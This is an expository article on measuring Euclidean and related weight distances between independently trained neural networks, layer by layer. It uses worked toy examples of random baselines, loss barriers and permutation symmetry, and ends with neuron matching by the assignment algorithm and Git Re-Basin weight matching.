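# Euclidean weight distance between independently trained neural networks: layer-by-layer comparison and its limits

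## What is compared: layers, weights and separately trained networks

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, called weights and biases. A training algorithm chooses their values by running the network on example data, measuring the error, changing every setting slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeating this many thousands of times. The Euclidean weight distance between two networks of the same design is the straight-line distance between their two lists of settings. Computing it requires only the two lists and no example data. Interpreting it is harder, because two networks trained separately for the same task can give nearly the same answers while their weights look unrelated. As a result, averaging two such networks weight by weight usually destroys what both had learned (Crisostomi, 2026, *Model Merging*).

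Researchers compare weights for several reasons. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, wanted to know whether training finds the same solution when only the random order of the examples changes. Other researchers want to merge two trained networks into one that needs no more computation to run than either. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, ask whether one published model derives from another, which matters to developers who want to enforce a licence. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, describe a growing field that treats trained weights as data.

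### Layers, neurons and filters

Most networks consist of layers. A layer takes a list of numbers x and returns another list z by the rule

z = activation(Wx + b)

W is a table of weights (a matrix), b is a list of biases, and the activation is a fixed function that acts on each number separately. One row of W, together with its bias, is a neuron. It multiplies each input by the corresponding weight, adds up the products and the bias, and passes the sum through the activation. A layer with 100 inputs and 50 neurons therefore has 5,000 weights and 50 biases. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) treats each row of the first layer's weights as one feature of the input, so two rows with the same weights and bias compute the same feature.

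The main activation in this literature is ReLU (rectified linear unit), where ReLU(t) equals t when t is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU neuron without a bias outputs zero on one half of the input space and rises at a constant slope on the other half. Each layer's output is the next layer's input. Layers before the final one are called hidden layers. The final layer usually has no ReLU, so that the network can output negative numbers.

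Networks for images mostly use convolutional filters. A filter is a small block of weights, often three pixels by three, that the network slides across the image, applying the same weights at every position. For a colour image with three channels, a three-by-three filter has 27 weights and a bias. It produces a map of values rather than the single number a neuron produces, but this hardly matters for comparing weights, because the 27 weights written out in a line correspond to one row of W.

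A very small network is enough to show most of the difficulties. Network A has two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output. The x1 neuron has weights (3, 0), the x2 neuron has weights (0, 1), all biases are zero, and the output weights are (1, 2). Written out, the network computes

f(x) = ReLU(3x1) + 2 ReLU(x2)

For the input (1, 1) it gives 3 + 2 = 5.

### Seeds, independent runs and related networks

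Training normally starts from random weights, which the software draws from a random number generator. The seed is the number that starts the generator, so the same seed produces the same draws. Seeds usually also fix the order in which the training examples arrive. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten runs at each of five sizes of language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (weights and biases together). The runs used the same data, code and settings, and only the seeds differed. The software shuffled documents before packing them into training sequences, so a new seed changed the sequences themselves as well as their order. Fixing the seed does not necessarily remove all randomness. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) lists hardware as another source, since the same calculation on the same processor can give minutely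 different results.

Independently trained networks share an architecture but start from separate random initialisations. "Independent" refers only to the starting weights. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent even if they saw identical training data or one learned by imitating the other's outputs. Ainsworth and colleagues vary both the initial weights and the data order, as do Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) in *BUMP*.

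Related networks are copies of one parent network that were trained further. For example, a language model is related to a version of it fine-tuned (trained further) on medical text. Frankle and colleagues also used related pairs. In some of their experiments the parent was untrained, so they copied one set of random weights and trained the two copies on different data orders. Kwok and colleagues copied a network partway through training, slightly disturbed one copy, and then trained both under identical conditions.

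This classification is easy to get wrong. The PolyPythias collection includes 160-million-parameter runs that are meant to differ from the original Pythia-160M model in only one respect, either the initial weights or the data order. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) checked this against the earliest saved weights. The runs with a new data order did share Pythia-160M's starting weights, but the original runs that should have had new starting weights shared both its starting weights and its data order. Anyone who relied on the run names would have reported distances between related networks as distances between independent ones.

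### One function, many parametrisations

The parametrisation of a network is its list of weights and biases. Its function is the map from inputs to outputs that those weights and biases define. Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019), in *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks with the ReLU activation*, point out that different parametrisations can give the same function. Their basic example is a network whose final layer contains only zeros, which outputs zero for every input, whatever the earlier layers contain.

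A symmetry is a change of weights that leaves the output the same for every possible input. Network A has such a symmetry even though every neuron contributes to its output. Swapping its two hidden neurons, along with their output weights, changes the hidden rows to (0, 1) and (3, 0) and the output weights to (2, 1). The resulting network, the swapped twin of network A, computes 2 ReLU(x2) + ReLU(3x1), which is the same sum in a different order. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), opens with this kind of swap. Han and colleagues note that it also works for convolutional filters.

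Two real training runs rarely compute exactly the same function, even when they score alike. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, yet the runs often chose different answers to individual multiple-choice questions. Agreement with the first run settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities. The runs differed only in their seeds, and their final losses (average errors) were within 5% of each other. After fine-tuning on a new task, their accuracy on combinations of cities left out of the fine-tuning data ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. The setting is artificial, but the result shows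 that networks with similar losses can behave differently, so measuring how far two functions differ requires comparing their outputs.

### Weight distance, function distance and loss barrier

Write θ for the full list of one network's weights and biases and θ′ for the other's, with both lists in the same order. The weight distance is

d(θ, θ′) = √( Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ′ᵢ)² )

The sum can run over a single neuron, a single layer or the whole network. For a matrix of weights, the same quantity is often called the Frobenius distance. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) follow the usual practice of joining the weights and biases of every layer end to end into one list. The squared distances of the layers therefore add up to the squared distance of the whole network.

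The first hidden rows of network A and its swapped twin are (3, 0) and (0, 1), which add 9 + 1 = 10 to the squared distance. The second hidden rows add another 10, and the output weights, (1, 2) and (2, 1), add 2. The weight distance is therefore √22, or about 4.69, even though the two networks give the same output for every input.

Suppose we change only network A's second output weight, from 2 to 0. The resulting network computes ReLU(3x1), so it ignores x2. Its weight distance from network A is 2.

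Function distance compares outputs instead. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, run both networks on the same N inputs and average the squared difference. Taking the square root puts the result back on the scale of the outputs:

D(f, g) = √( (1/N) Σᵢ |f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)|² )

They found that a few hundred examples generally give an estimate within a few percent. The inputs come from the data that the networks are meant to handle, and the answer depends on that choice. Four inputs are enough for the small networks:

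| Input (x1, x2) | Network A | Swapped twin | Version that ignores x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| (1, −1) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (−1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On these inputs, the function distance from network A to its twin is 0, and the distance from A to the version that ignores x2 is √2, about 1.41. If x2 had been negative in every test input, the second distance would also have been 0, and the comparison would not have revealed the missing connection.

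Benjamin and colleagues also tracked both distances during training. They trained a convolutional network from three random initialisations on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The three runs' weights started far apart and moved further apart, while their outputs started nearly the same, changed in almost the same way during the first stage of training, and separated only later. All three runs fitted the training images perfectly and classified about half of the test images correctly. The results show that the two distances can change differently during training, but three runs of one small network cannot establish a general rule.

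The loss barrier looks at the networks that lie between the two. Let L(θ) be the loss of the network with weights θ on some set of data. Mixing the two lists of weights in proportions λ and 1 − λ gives a new network for every λ between 0 and 1, and together these networks form the straight line from one to the other. The loss barrier is the largest rise in loss along that line, above what one would get by mixing the two endpoint losses in the same proportions:

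B(θ, θ′) = max over λ of { L(λθ + (1 − λ)θ′) − [λL(θ) + (1 − λ)L(θ′)] }

Ito and colleagues, Kwok and colleagues, and *REPAIR* (2022) use this form. *REPAIR* reports that the barrier between unmodified independent networks is typically large. Frankle and colleagues subtracted the average error rate of the two endpoints. Ainsworth and colleagues and Kiss and colleagues subtract the average loss, provided that the two networks have about equal losses. The two formulas agree when the losses are equal.

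Frankle and colleagues judged whether two training runs had found the same solution by measuring the barrier, the rise in error along the straight line between the two sets of trained weights. When they trained two copies of a network from the same random weights but with the data in different orders, the error along this line rose to the level of random guessing for every network they tried except the smallest. When they trained the network briefly before copying it, the barrier nearly disappeared. For ResNet-20, a standard image classifier, this took 3% of training.

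For the small networks, suppose the correct answers are network A's own outputs in the table and the loss is the mean squared error. Network A and its twin then both have a loss of 0. Halfway between them, each hidden neuron is the average of the x1 neuron and the x2 neuron, with weights (1.5, 0.5), and both output weights are 1.5. The four outputs are 6, 3, 0 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 2 and 0. The loss there is 1.25, the highest on the line, so the barrier is 1.25. Sharma, Kwok and Denton (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, report that the line between two reordered versions of one trained network also tends to cross a region of high loss.

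There is no barrier between network A and the version that ignores x2, because the loss rises steadily from 0 to 2 and never exceeds the interpolated endpoint losses. (Subtracting the plain average of the endpoint losses would give a barrier of 1 only because one endpoint is worse than the other, so that formula needs networks of similar quality.) So neither a zero barrier nor a high one shows whether two networks compute the same function.

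Weight distance wrongly puts the twin, whose outputs match network A's on every possible input, more than twice as far from A as a network that has lost one of its two inputs. Much of the error comes from comparing the x1 neuron of one network with the x2 neuron of the other, and an algorithm that pairs the neurons properly would remove that part of the error in this case. But independently trained networks are not exact twins, and their neurons have no labels. When the weight distance between two of them is large, it is unclear how much of it reflects a difference in what they compute and how much reflects a different way of writing the same function.

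## Distances between corresponding neurons, filters and layers

The simplest way to compare two networks is to pair each neuron in one with the neuron at the same position in the same layer of the other. This pairing gave the distance of √22 between network A and its twin. Position was a poor way to match neurons in that case, but the formulas are the same for any pairing.

### From one neuron to the whole network

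A neuron's weights and bias together form one vector. The distance between neuron i of one network and its partner in the other is

dᵢ = √( Σⱼ (Wᵢⱼ − W′ᵢⱼ)² + (bᵢ − b′ᵢ)² )

For a filter, the sum runs over all the weights in its block. Every weight counts equally. A difference of 0.1 in the weight on an input that is always zero adds as much to the distance as the same difference in the weight on the input that determines the output.

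Summing over all the rows gives the layer's Frobenius distance,

‖W − W′‖ = √( Σᵢ Σⱼ (Wᵢⱼ − W′ᵢⱼ)² )

and the squared differences of the biases, if wanted, go under the same root. Since only the squares add up, fifty neurons that each differ by 2 give a layer distance of √(50 × 4), about 14.1, rather than 100. Two layers with distances of 3 and 4 give a network distance of 5.

This addition works only if each weight belongs to exactly one neuron. *FlowGenesis* (2026), which compares networks trained from different seeds, describes a neuron by its incoming weights, outgoing weights and bias. This describes the neuron more fully, but adding up such vectors over a whole network would count each weight between two hidden layers twice, once as outgoing and once as incoming.

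Large layers dominate the network-wide distance. For example, an image network might have 64 filters of 27 weights in its first layer (1,728 weights) and 512 filters of 4,608 weights in its last convolutional layer (about 2.4 million). If every weight in both layers differs by 0.01, the first layer adds 0.17 to the squared distance and the last adds 236. In practice the imbalance is milder, because a common way of initialising ReLU networks gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs, so filters with more inputs start with smaller weights. A layer's squared norm (the sum of its squared weights) then starts at about twice its number of filters, which is 128 for the first layer and 1,024 for the last. If both layers differ by the same fraction of their norm, the last still contributes eight times as much to the squared distance. A small layer can therefore change completely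 with little effect on the network-wide distance.

### Relative distance, cosine, correlation and spectral norm

One remedy is to divide each layer's distance by the layer's norm:

relative distance = ‖W − W′‖ / ‖W‖

Dividing the distance between two corresponding layers by the norm of one network's layer makes layers of different sizes comparable. The result differs slightly depending on which network's norm is used, unless the two norms are equal.

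Cosine similarity compares only the directions of the two vectors:

cos(W, W′) = Σᵢⱼ WᵢⱼW′ᵢⱼ / (‖W‖ ‖W′‖)

The cosine similarity between two layers' weights is 1 when one layer is a positive multiple of the other, 0 when they are orthogonal, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) call this "matrix similarity" in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*. They consider it usable for successive snapshots of one training run, where an update does not reshuffle the neurons, but expect it to fail between networks trained differently.

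Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity between two vectors after subtracting each vector's own mean. Multiplying a filter by a positive number or adding the same constant to all its weights does not change the correlation. Ignoring an added constant is questionable for filters, since adding one makes the filter respond more strongly to uniformly bright patches.

The spectral norm of the difference is the largest factor by which the matrix W − W′ stretches any input:

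‖W − W′‖₂ = max over x of |(W − W′)x| / |x|

The spectral norm of the difference between two layers' weight matrices bounds how far apart the layers' weighted sums can be for an input of length 1. It never exceeds the Frobenius distance, and the two are equal only when all the rows of the difference matrix are multiples of a single row.

Network A's hidden layer has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). Comparing it with three altered versions shows how the measures differ:

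| Altered hidden layer | Frobenius distance | Relative distance | Cosine | Pearson correlation | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows swapped (the twin) | 4.47 | 1.41 | 0 | −0.67 | 4.47 |
| Every weight doubled | 3.16 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 3.00 |
| 1 added to every weight | 2.00 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 1 | 2.00 |

For the input (1, 1), network A and its twin both output 5. Doubling network A's hidden weights without changing its output weights raises the output to 10, and adding 1 to each hidden weight instead raises it to 11. All five measures rank the twin as less similar to network A than these two altered networks, although only the twin computes the same function as network A. Correlation cannot distinguish the altered networks from network A.

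### The distance between unrelated layers

Is a distance of 45 between two layers large? The answer comes from expanding the square. For any two vectors a and b,

|a − b|² = |a|² + |b|² − 2a·b

where a·b is the sum of the products of their entries. Suppose that the entries are independent random numbers with mean zero. About half the products are then positive and half negative, so most of the sum cancels. With N entries, what remains grows like √N, whereas |a||b| grows like N. The cosine, which is the ratio of the two, is therefore typically about 1/√N. In high dimensions, unrelated vectors are almost orthogonal, and

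|a − b| ≈ √(|a|² + |b|²)

If the norms are equal, the distance is √2 times the norm.

Two layers with 512 inputs and 512 neurons, initialised independently with weight variance 2/512, have 262,144 weights each. Each layer's squared norm is about 262,144 × 2/512 = 1,024, so its norm is about 32. The cosine between the layers is typically within about 1/512, or 0.002, of zero. Their distance is √2,048, or about 45.3, and varies by only about 0.06 between random pairs, so measuring it gives almost no information beyond the two norms.

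The distance also falls slowly as the layers become more alike. With both norms fixed at 32, a cosine similarity of 0.1 gives a distance of 42.9, and a cosine of 0.5 still gives 32. A raw distance therefore needs a baseline, which can be either √(|a|² + |b|²) or a measured distance between networks known to be unrelated.

In the same example, the difference between two unrelated layers has a spectral norm of about 4 and stretches a typical input by a factor of about 2. A difference concentrated in a single direction could give the same Frobenius distance of 45.3, but its spectral norm would also be 45.3, and it would have a far greater effect on inputs in that direction.

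Vectors with fewer weights are more likely to look similar by chance. The cosine between two unrelated neurons with 512 weights typically differs from zero by about 0.04, compared with about 0.19 for two unrelated filters with 27 weights. A few similar-looking filters in the first layers of two image networks are therefore weak evidence that the networks are similar.

The baseline assumes random draws, which trained weights are not, but it still holds closely in image networks compared by position. In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of VGG16, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The cosine between the weights of corresponding layers was −0.009 to 0.072 for two copies with different seeds and 0.45 to 0.98 for two copies with the same seed. If the norms match, the relative distances are about 1.36 to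 1.42 for different seeds and 0.2 to 1.05 for the same seed. Matching norms are a reasonable assumption because, in three other architectures, Tian and colleagues found that the variance of each layer's weights stayed nearly constant from seed to seed and that most layer means were close to zero.

Tian and colleagues had a practical reason to compare layer cosines. Fast Geometric Ensembling, a 2018 method by Garipov and colleagues, finds low-loss curves between trained networks. Its published script used seed 1 by default, so running it twice without changing the seed produced two networks with the same initial weights. Layer cosines would have quickly revealed this mistake. When Tian and colleagues applied the method to networks trained with different seeds, the loss along the curve rose above 1.15, compared with about 0.01 for a well-trained network.

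A cosine near zero can still be well above chance. In one pair of ResNet-18 networks, Tian and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.039 for a late layer that normally has about 2.4 million weights, where chance would give about 0.0007. A small shared mean could explain this. If the weights in both layers average a fifth of their standard deviation below zero, the cosine is about 0.04 even with no other resemblance. Pearson correlation would remove this effect. A cosine of 0.039 shortens the distance by only 2%, so a statistically clear similarity may not be noticeable in the distance.

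Results for language models are similar. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) trained four small models, one for each combination of two seeds and two datasets (general web text and mathematical text). The embedding matrices, which hold a vector for each word or word fragment, were clearly similar between models with the same seed, even if the data differed, but showed no significant similarity across seeds, even if the data were the same. Some attention matrices did show block-like patterns across seeds, so training on shared data may produce a coarse common structure without making individual weights agree.

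The baseline can also result from the network's design, regardless of what the network has learned. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) adapted a frozen model to predict brain activity from films using LoRA, which adds an update BA, the product of two thin matrices, to each frozen matrix and trains only A and B. Over 15 seeds, the updates had an average cosine of 0.026 and a relative distance of 1.396, almost exactly the √(2 × (1 − 0.026)) that the formula gives for equal norms. Yet the changes the updates made to the final predictions had a correlation of 0.934. The updates' spectral norm (largest singular value) was 0.6 to 0.8 times that of the frozen matrix, so they were not negligible. Updates from different seeds are nearly orthogonal, whatever they compute, because A starts as a random matrix and hardly changes during training.

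Some researchers compare weight matrices by the cosine between their Gram matrices. The Gram matrix of W, WᵀW, contains the dot product of each pair of columns of W. Its diagonal entries are sums of squares, so they are positive, which makes the average cosine positive even for unrelated matrices and makes zero the wrong baseline. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) drew 1,000 pairs of random matrices of the shape it was studying and found an average cosine of 0.1427 between their Gram matrices, which matched the theoretical value. For matrices with r rows, d columns and normally distributed entries, that value is about r/(r + d + 1).

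When no formula is available for the baseline, it can be estimated by simulation. Zhu and colleagues generate artificial copies of a model that would be statistically interchangeable with the original if the two models under test had independent random initialisations. They then check whether the real pair is more similar than the pairs involving copies. This gives an exact p-value (the probability of at least that much similarity by chance) under stated assumptions about architecture and training. The tests correctly identified every pair that was not independent among all 210 pairs of 21 published language models.

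### Weights and biases in one vector

Putting a neuron's bias into the same vector as its weights is convenient, but it mixes quantities in different units. In the 512-by-512 example, each neuron has 512 weights and one bias, and two unrelated neurons have a squared weight distance of 4. If their biases differ by 0.1, the bias difference accounts for 0.25% of the combined squared distance. But it shifts the neuron's sum by 0.1 whatever the input, while the effects of the weight differences vary with the input and can cancel.

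The bias's share of the squared distance also depends on the arbitrary scale of the inputs. Suppose two neurons have weights (3, 4) and (3, 1) and biases 1 and 0, and read pixels whose brightness runs from 0 to 1. The weights contribute 9 to the squared distance and the bias contributes 1, so the distance is √10, about 3.16. If the brightness runs from 0 to 255 instead, every weight must be divided by 255 for the neurons to give the same results on the same picture, while the biases stay the same. The weights now contribute about 0.00014 and the bias still contributes 1, so the distance is almost exactly 1. The bias's share of the squared distance has risen from 10% to more than 99.9%.

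Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2018), in *Layer rotation*, avoid the problem by leaving out biases and measuring only the weights that multiply inputs. This can miss differences in how neurons behave. A neuron with weights (3, 0) and bias 0 responds to any positive x1, while one with the same weights and a bias of −10 stays at zero until x1 passes 3.33, yet the distance between them is zero when biases are left out. Reporting weight and bias distances separately loses less information, though a bias difference may still mean nothing, because a normalisation layer placed after the neuron can cancel it.

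### A layer's change over its own training

Many published layer-by-layer measurements compare a network with an earlier version of itself. Agrawal, Tendle and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Layer-Wise Weight Change*, define relative weight change as

RWC = Σ |wₜ − wₜ₋₁| / Σ |wₜ₋₁|

where the sums run over the weights of one layer and t counts passes through the training data. They tracked it for 150 passes in three image networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and AlexNet) on four datasets, averaging over five seeds. Later layers generally changed more than early ones, but not always. In VGG-19 trained on handwritten digits, for instance, the later layers changed least.

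Agrawal and colleagues treat small relative weight changes as a sign that a layer is nearing its optimum. However, the measure cannot distinguish progress from aimless movement. A weight that alternates between 1.0 and 1.1 changes by about 10% each time without making progress, and the constant learning rate they used tends to keep weights moving. The measure also gives no information about another network. Two independent runs can both reach a relative weight change of zero and still be separated by √2 times the norm of their weights.

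Comparisons between layers also depend on the stage of training. In plain gradient descent, one step changes a layer by the learning rate times the norm of its gradient, so the layer's relative change is the learning rate divided by the ratio of weight norm to gradient norm. *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* (2017) measured this ratio in a version of AlexNet after a single step and found 5.76 for the weights of the first convolutional layer and 1,345 for those of the last fully connected layer. With the same learning rate for both, the relative change would be more than 200 times larger in the first layer than in the last, the opposite of the trend that Agrawal and colleagues report over whole training runs.

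Measuring from the initial weights instead of the previous step gives the net change. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) divided each layer's Euclidean distance from its initial weights by the square root of its number of parameters to get a typical change per weight. They also recorded the largest change in any single weight. They tested each layer's importance by restoring its initial weights after training and leaving the other layers unchanged. In a small network for handwritten digits, this ruined the predictions when done to the first layer but made little difference when done to any other. Neither distance obviously tracked that pattern. Replacing any layer with newly drawn random weights reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. The later layers therefore needed their particular initial weights but not what they had learned, and their distance from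 those initial weights does not show this.

Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer measured how far each layer's weights rotated from their initial values, using cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle between them). In five image-classification tasks, nearly all layers reached a cosine distance of 1 in the runs with the highest test accuracy. Other runs rotated much less and fitted the training images about as well, but their test accuracy was up to 30% worse. A distance of 1 is also what would be expected between unrelated random weights, so by this measure the best networks ended up no more similar to their own initial weights than to a new random set.

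By contrast, fine-tuning changes a language model's weights only slightly, and the directions of the changes may be more informative than their sizes. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) compares the changes made by two training recipes in a 40-layer model for chess reasoning. In layer 0, the changes had norms of 0.085 and 0.184, each summed over seven matrices. A single Frobenius norm over all seven matrices would be smaller, because it is the square root of the sum of their squared norms. The cosine between the two changes averaged 0.052 over the first 27 layers and −0.011 over the last 13. The changes therefore had a faint common direction in the early layers, which the norms alone would not have revealed.

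### Correlated kernels in ResNet-50

Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2019), in *Paradox in Deep Neural Networks*, made an early large-scale comparison of independent and related pairs of networks. Within each layer, they paired the two networks' convolutional filters (kernels) one to one by highest Pearson correlation, then averaged the correlations. They applied this to 329 small ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and to 20 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. To compare behaviour, they measured accuracy under eight kinds of image distortion, such as blur, noise and reduced contrast, and correlated the two networks' accuracies across all conditions.

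The correlation between two networks' weights and the correlation between their accuracies were expected to agree, but often did not. A ResNet-50 called N1 had a weight correlation of 0.99 with each of its fine-tuned offspring, but only 0.13 with N2, a network trained separately from scratch. Yet the accuracies of N2 were almost perfectly correlated with those of an N1 offspring fine-tuned on all eight distortions. Two offspring of N1, one fine-tuned on reduced contrast and the other on all the distortions, had a weight correlation that rounds to 1.00, but their accuracies were almost uncorrelated.

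The second result is less paradoxical than it looks, because a correlation near 1 can obscure differences that a distance would show. For vectors with equal norms and mean zero, a correlation of 0.99 corresponds to a relative distance of √0.02, or 14% of the layer's norm, and a correlation of 0.999 corresponds to 4.5%. Accuracy is also a coarse measure of behaviour, because two networks can have the same accuracy under every distortion and still make mistakes on different images.

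The layer-by-layer profile of distances between N1 and its offspring did locate a functional change. One convolutional layer in the middle of the network, with 66,048 of about 25.6 million parameters, deviated more than the others. When Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner copied that layer into N1 from the offspring trained on all eight distortions, N1's average accuracy under distortion rose by 2% to 0.55, and it improved on every type. Copying all the convolutional layers while keeping N1's own final layer brought N1 up to the offspring's level. Layers could be copied this way because fine-tuning had left the kernels in the same order, so each copied kernel's weights still matched its input channels.

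The kernel order was unknown for N1 and N2, and the average correlation of 0.13 depends on how the kernels were paired. Choosing the pairs with the highest correlations raises the average even for unrelated kernels. Among 64 random kernels with 576 weights each, the best partner for a given kernel has a correlation of about 0.1. This correlation is higher with shorter kernels or more candidates, so much of the 0.13 may come from the selection.

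## Reordered neurons and the search for the right pairing

Ordinary training does not fix the order of the neurons in a hidden layer, so two independent runs may learn similar neurons but store them at different positions, as in network A and its twin. The remedy is to reorder the second network's neurons, without changing its function, to make the distance between the networks' weights as small as possible.

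### Reordering without changing the function

A permutation matrix P has a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a matrix by P from the left reorders its rows, and multiplying it by Pᵀ (P with its rows and columns exchanged) from the right reorders its columns in the same way. To reorder the neurons of hidden layer l, replace

Wₗ → PWₗ,  bₗ → Pbₗ,  Wₗ₊₁ → Wₗ₊₁Pᵀ

The third replacement makes sure that each weight in the next layer still multiplies the output of the same neuron.

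To see that the function is unchanged, let h = activation(Wₗx + bₗ) be the layer's original output. The activation acts on each number separately, so reordering its inputs reorders its outputs in the same way, and the reordered layer outputs Ph. The next layer then computes Wₗ₊₁PᵀPh, which equals the original Wₗ₊₁h because PᵀP is the identity matrix. For network A, the matrix P with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) produces the swapped twin.

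Zhao and colleagues trace this symmetry to a 1990 paper by Robert Hecht-Nielsen. It holds for any activation that applies the same function to every neuron separately. The network's inputs and outputs must keep their order, because each has a fixed meaning. Some designs also limit reordering in the hidden layers. Ainsworth and colleagues note that group normalisation, which rescales neurons in groups defined by their position, does not allow arbitrary reordering. They also found that ConvNeXt, an image network, has surprisingly few permutation symmetries. Many of its filters take input from only one channel, which ties the order of a layer's outputs to the order of its inputs.

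A hidden layer of n neurons has n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible orders, and a network's total is the product of these numbers across its hidden layers. Reordering gives Network A only 2! = 2 equivalent versions, itself and its twin. A layer of 512 neurons has more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ possible orders. For ResNet-50, Ainsworth and colleagues give a total of about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹, compared with at most 10⁸² atoms in the observable universe.

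All these copies have the same norm, because reordering moves weights without changing their values. The copy closest to another network is therefore the one whose weights have the largest dot product with that network's weights, by the formula for |a − b|² in the previous section.

### Pairing the neurons of one layer

Suppose a layer has three neurons with two weights each. In one network their weights are (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 5), and in the other they are (7, 1), (1, 4) and (3, 1). The squared distances between all possible partners are:

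| | (7, 1) | (1, 4) | (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 36 | 9 | 4 |
| (4, 1) | 9 | 18 | 1 |
| (1, 5) | 52 | 1 | 20 |

A matching selects three cells, one in each row and one in each column, and we add their entries. Pairing by position selects the diagonal, which gives a total of 36 + 18 + 20 = 74 and a distance of √74 ≈ 8.60. Taking the smallest entries first lowers the total but does not minimize it. This method pairs (4, 1) with (3, 1) and (1, 5) with (1, 4), which add 1 each, and leaves (1, 1) with (7, 1), which adds 36, for a total of 38.

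Finding the cheapest matching is the linear assignment problem, for which Harold Kuhn published an efficient exact method in 1955. The method works because subtracting a number from every cell in a row lowers the cost of every matching by that number, since each matching uses exactly one cell of the row. The same is true of columns. Subtracting the smallest entry of each row (4, 1 and 1) and then 8 from the first column leaves:

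| | (7, 1) | (1, 4) | (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 24 | 5 | 0 |
| (4, 1) | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| (1, 5) | 43 | 0 | 19 |

No entry is negative, so a matching that uses only zeros has the smallest possible total. Here, the zeros pair (1, 1) with (3, 1), (4, 1) with (7, 1), and (1, 5) with (1, 4). The original squared distances for these pairs add up to 4 + 9 + 1 = 14, so the matched distance is √14, or 3.74. When the zeros do not allow a complete matching, the algorithm makes further subtractions. The work grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons, so a layer of 512 neurons is easy to match even though its neurons can be ordered in about 10¹¹⁶⁶ ways.

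This is enough for a network with a single hidden layer. The squared distance for each pair then also includes the outgoing weights, each of which belongs to exactly one hidden neuron. For network A and its twin, pairing neurons by position gives a total squared distance of 22, as calculated earlier, whereas pairing the x1 neurons with each other and the x2 neurons with each other gives 0.

Zhu and colleagues fill the table with cosine similarities instead of squared distances and look for the matching with the highest total. Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the weight vectors, so this matching does not always give the smallest Euclidean distance.

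### Why several hidden layers are harder

The weight matrix between two hidden layers has one row for each neuron of the later layer and one column for each neuron of the earlier layer. Reordering both layers of the second network turns W′ₗ into PₗW′ₗPₗ₋₁ᵀ. Leaving biases aside, the task is to choose all the permutations together so as to minimise

Σₗ ‖Wₗ − PₗW′ₗPₗ₋₁ᵀ‖²

Suppose a neuron in the second hidden layer has weights (5, 1) and a possible partner in the other network has weights (1, 5). Their squared distance is 32 if the first hidden layer keeps its order and 0 if its two neurons swap places. The distances used to pair neurons in the second layer therefore depend on the order of the first layer, and the best order for the first layer depends on the order of the second.

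Ainsworth and colleagues proved that this joint problem is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. Their proof starts from the quadratic assignment problem, a classic example being how to place factories on sites to minimise the transport between them. In that problem a single permutation reorders both the rows and the columns of a matrix, whereas matching networks allows a different permutation for each. To force the two permutations to be the same, Ainsworth and colleagues add a large multiple of the identity matrix to one matrix and subtract it from the other. An efficient algorithm for matching networks would therefore also solve the quadratic assignment problem.

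This result covers the worst case, and typical trained networks may be easier. But it means that a practical algorithm gives only an upper bound on the smallest possible distance, because the algorithm may miss a better pairing.

### Weight matching, one layer at a time

Ainsworth and colleagues' weight matching algorithm reorders one hidden layer at a time, keeping the others fixed. The score for pairing two neurons is the dot product of their incoming weights plus the dot product of their outgoing weights, with the neighbouring layers in their current order. Finding the pairing with the highest total score is an ordinary assignment problem. The algorithm goes through the hidden layers in random order, solves this problem for each, and repeats until no layer changes. Every change increases the total dot product and there are only finitely many orders, so the algorithm eventually stops.

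The method needs no data and runs quickly. On one graphics processor, it took 3 seconds for a network with three layers of 512 neurons and 33 seconds for ResNet-50. In a few tests, it also exactly recovered a known random reordering after three or four passes over the layers.

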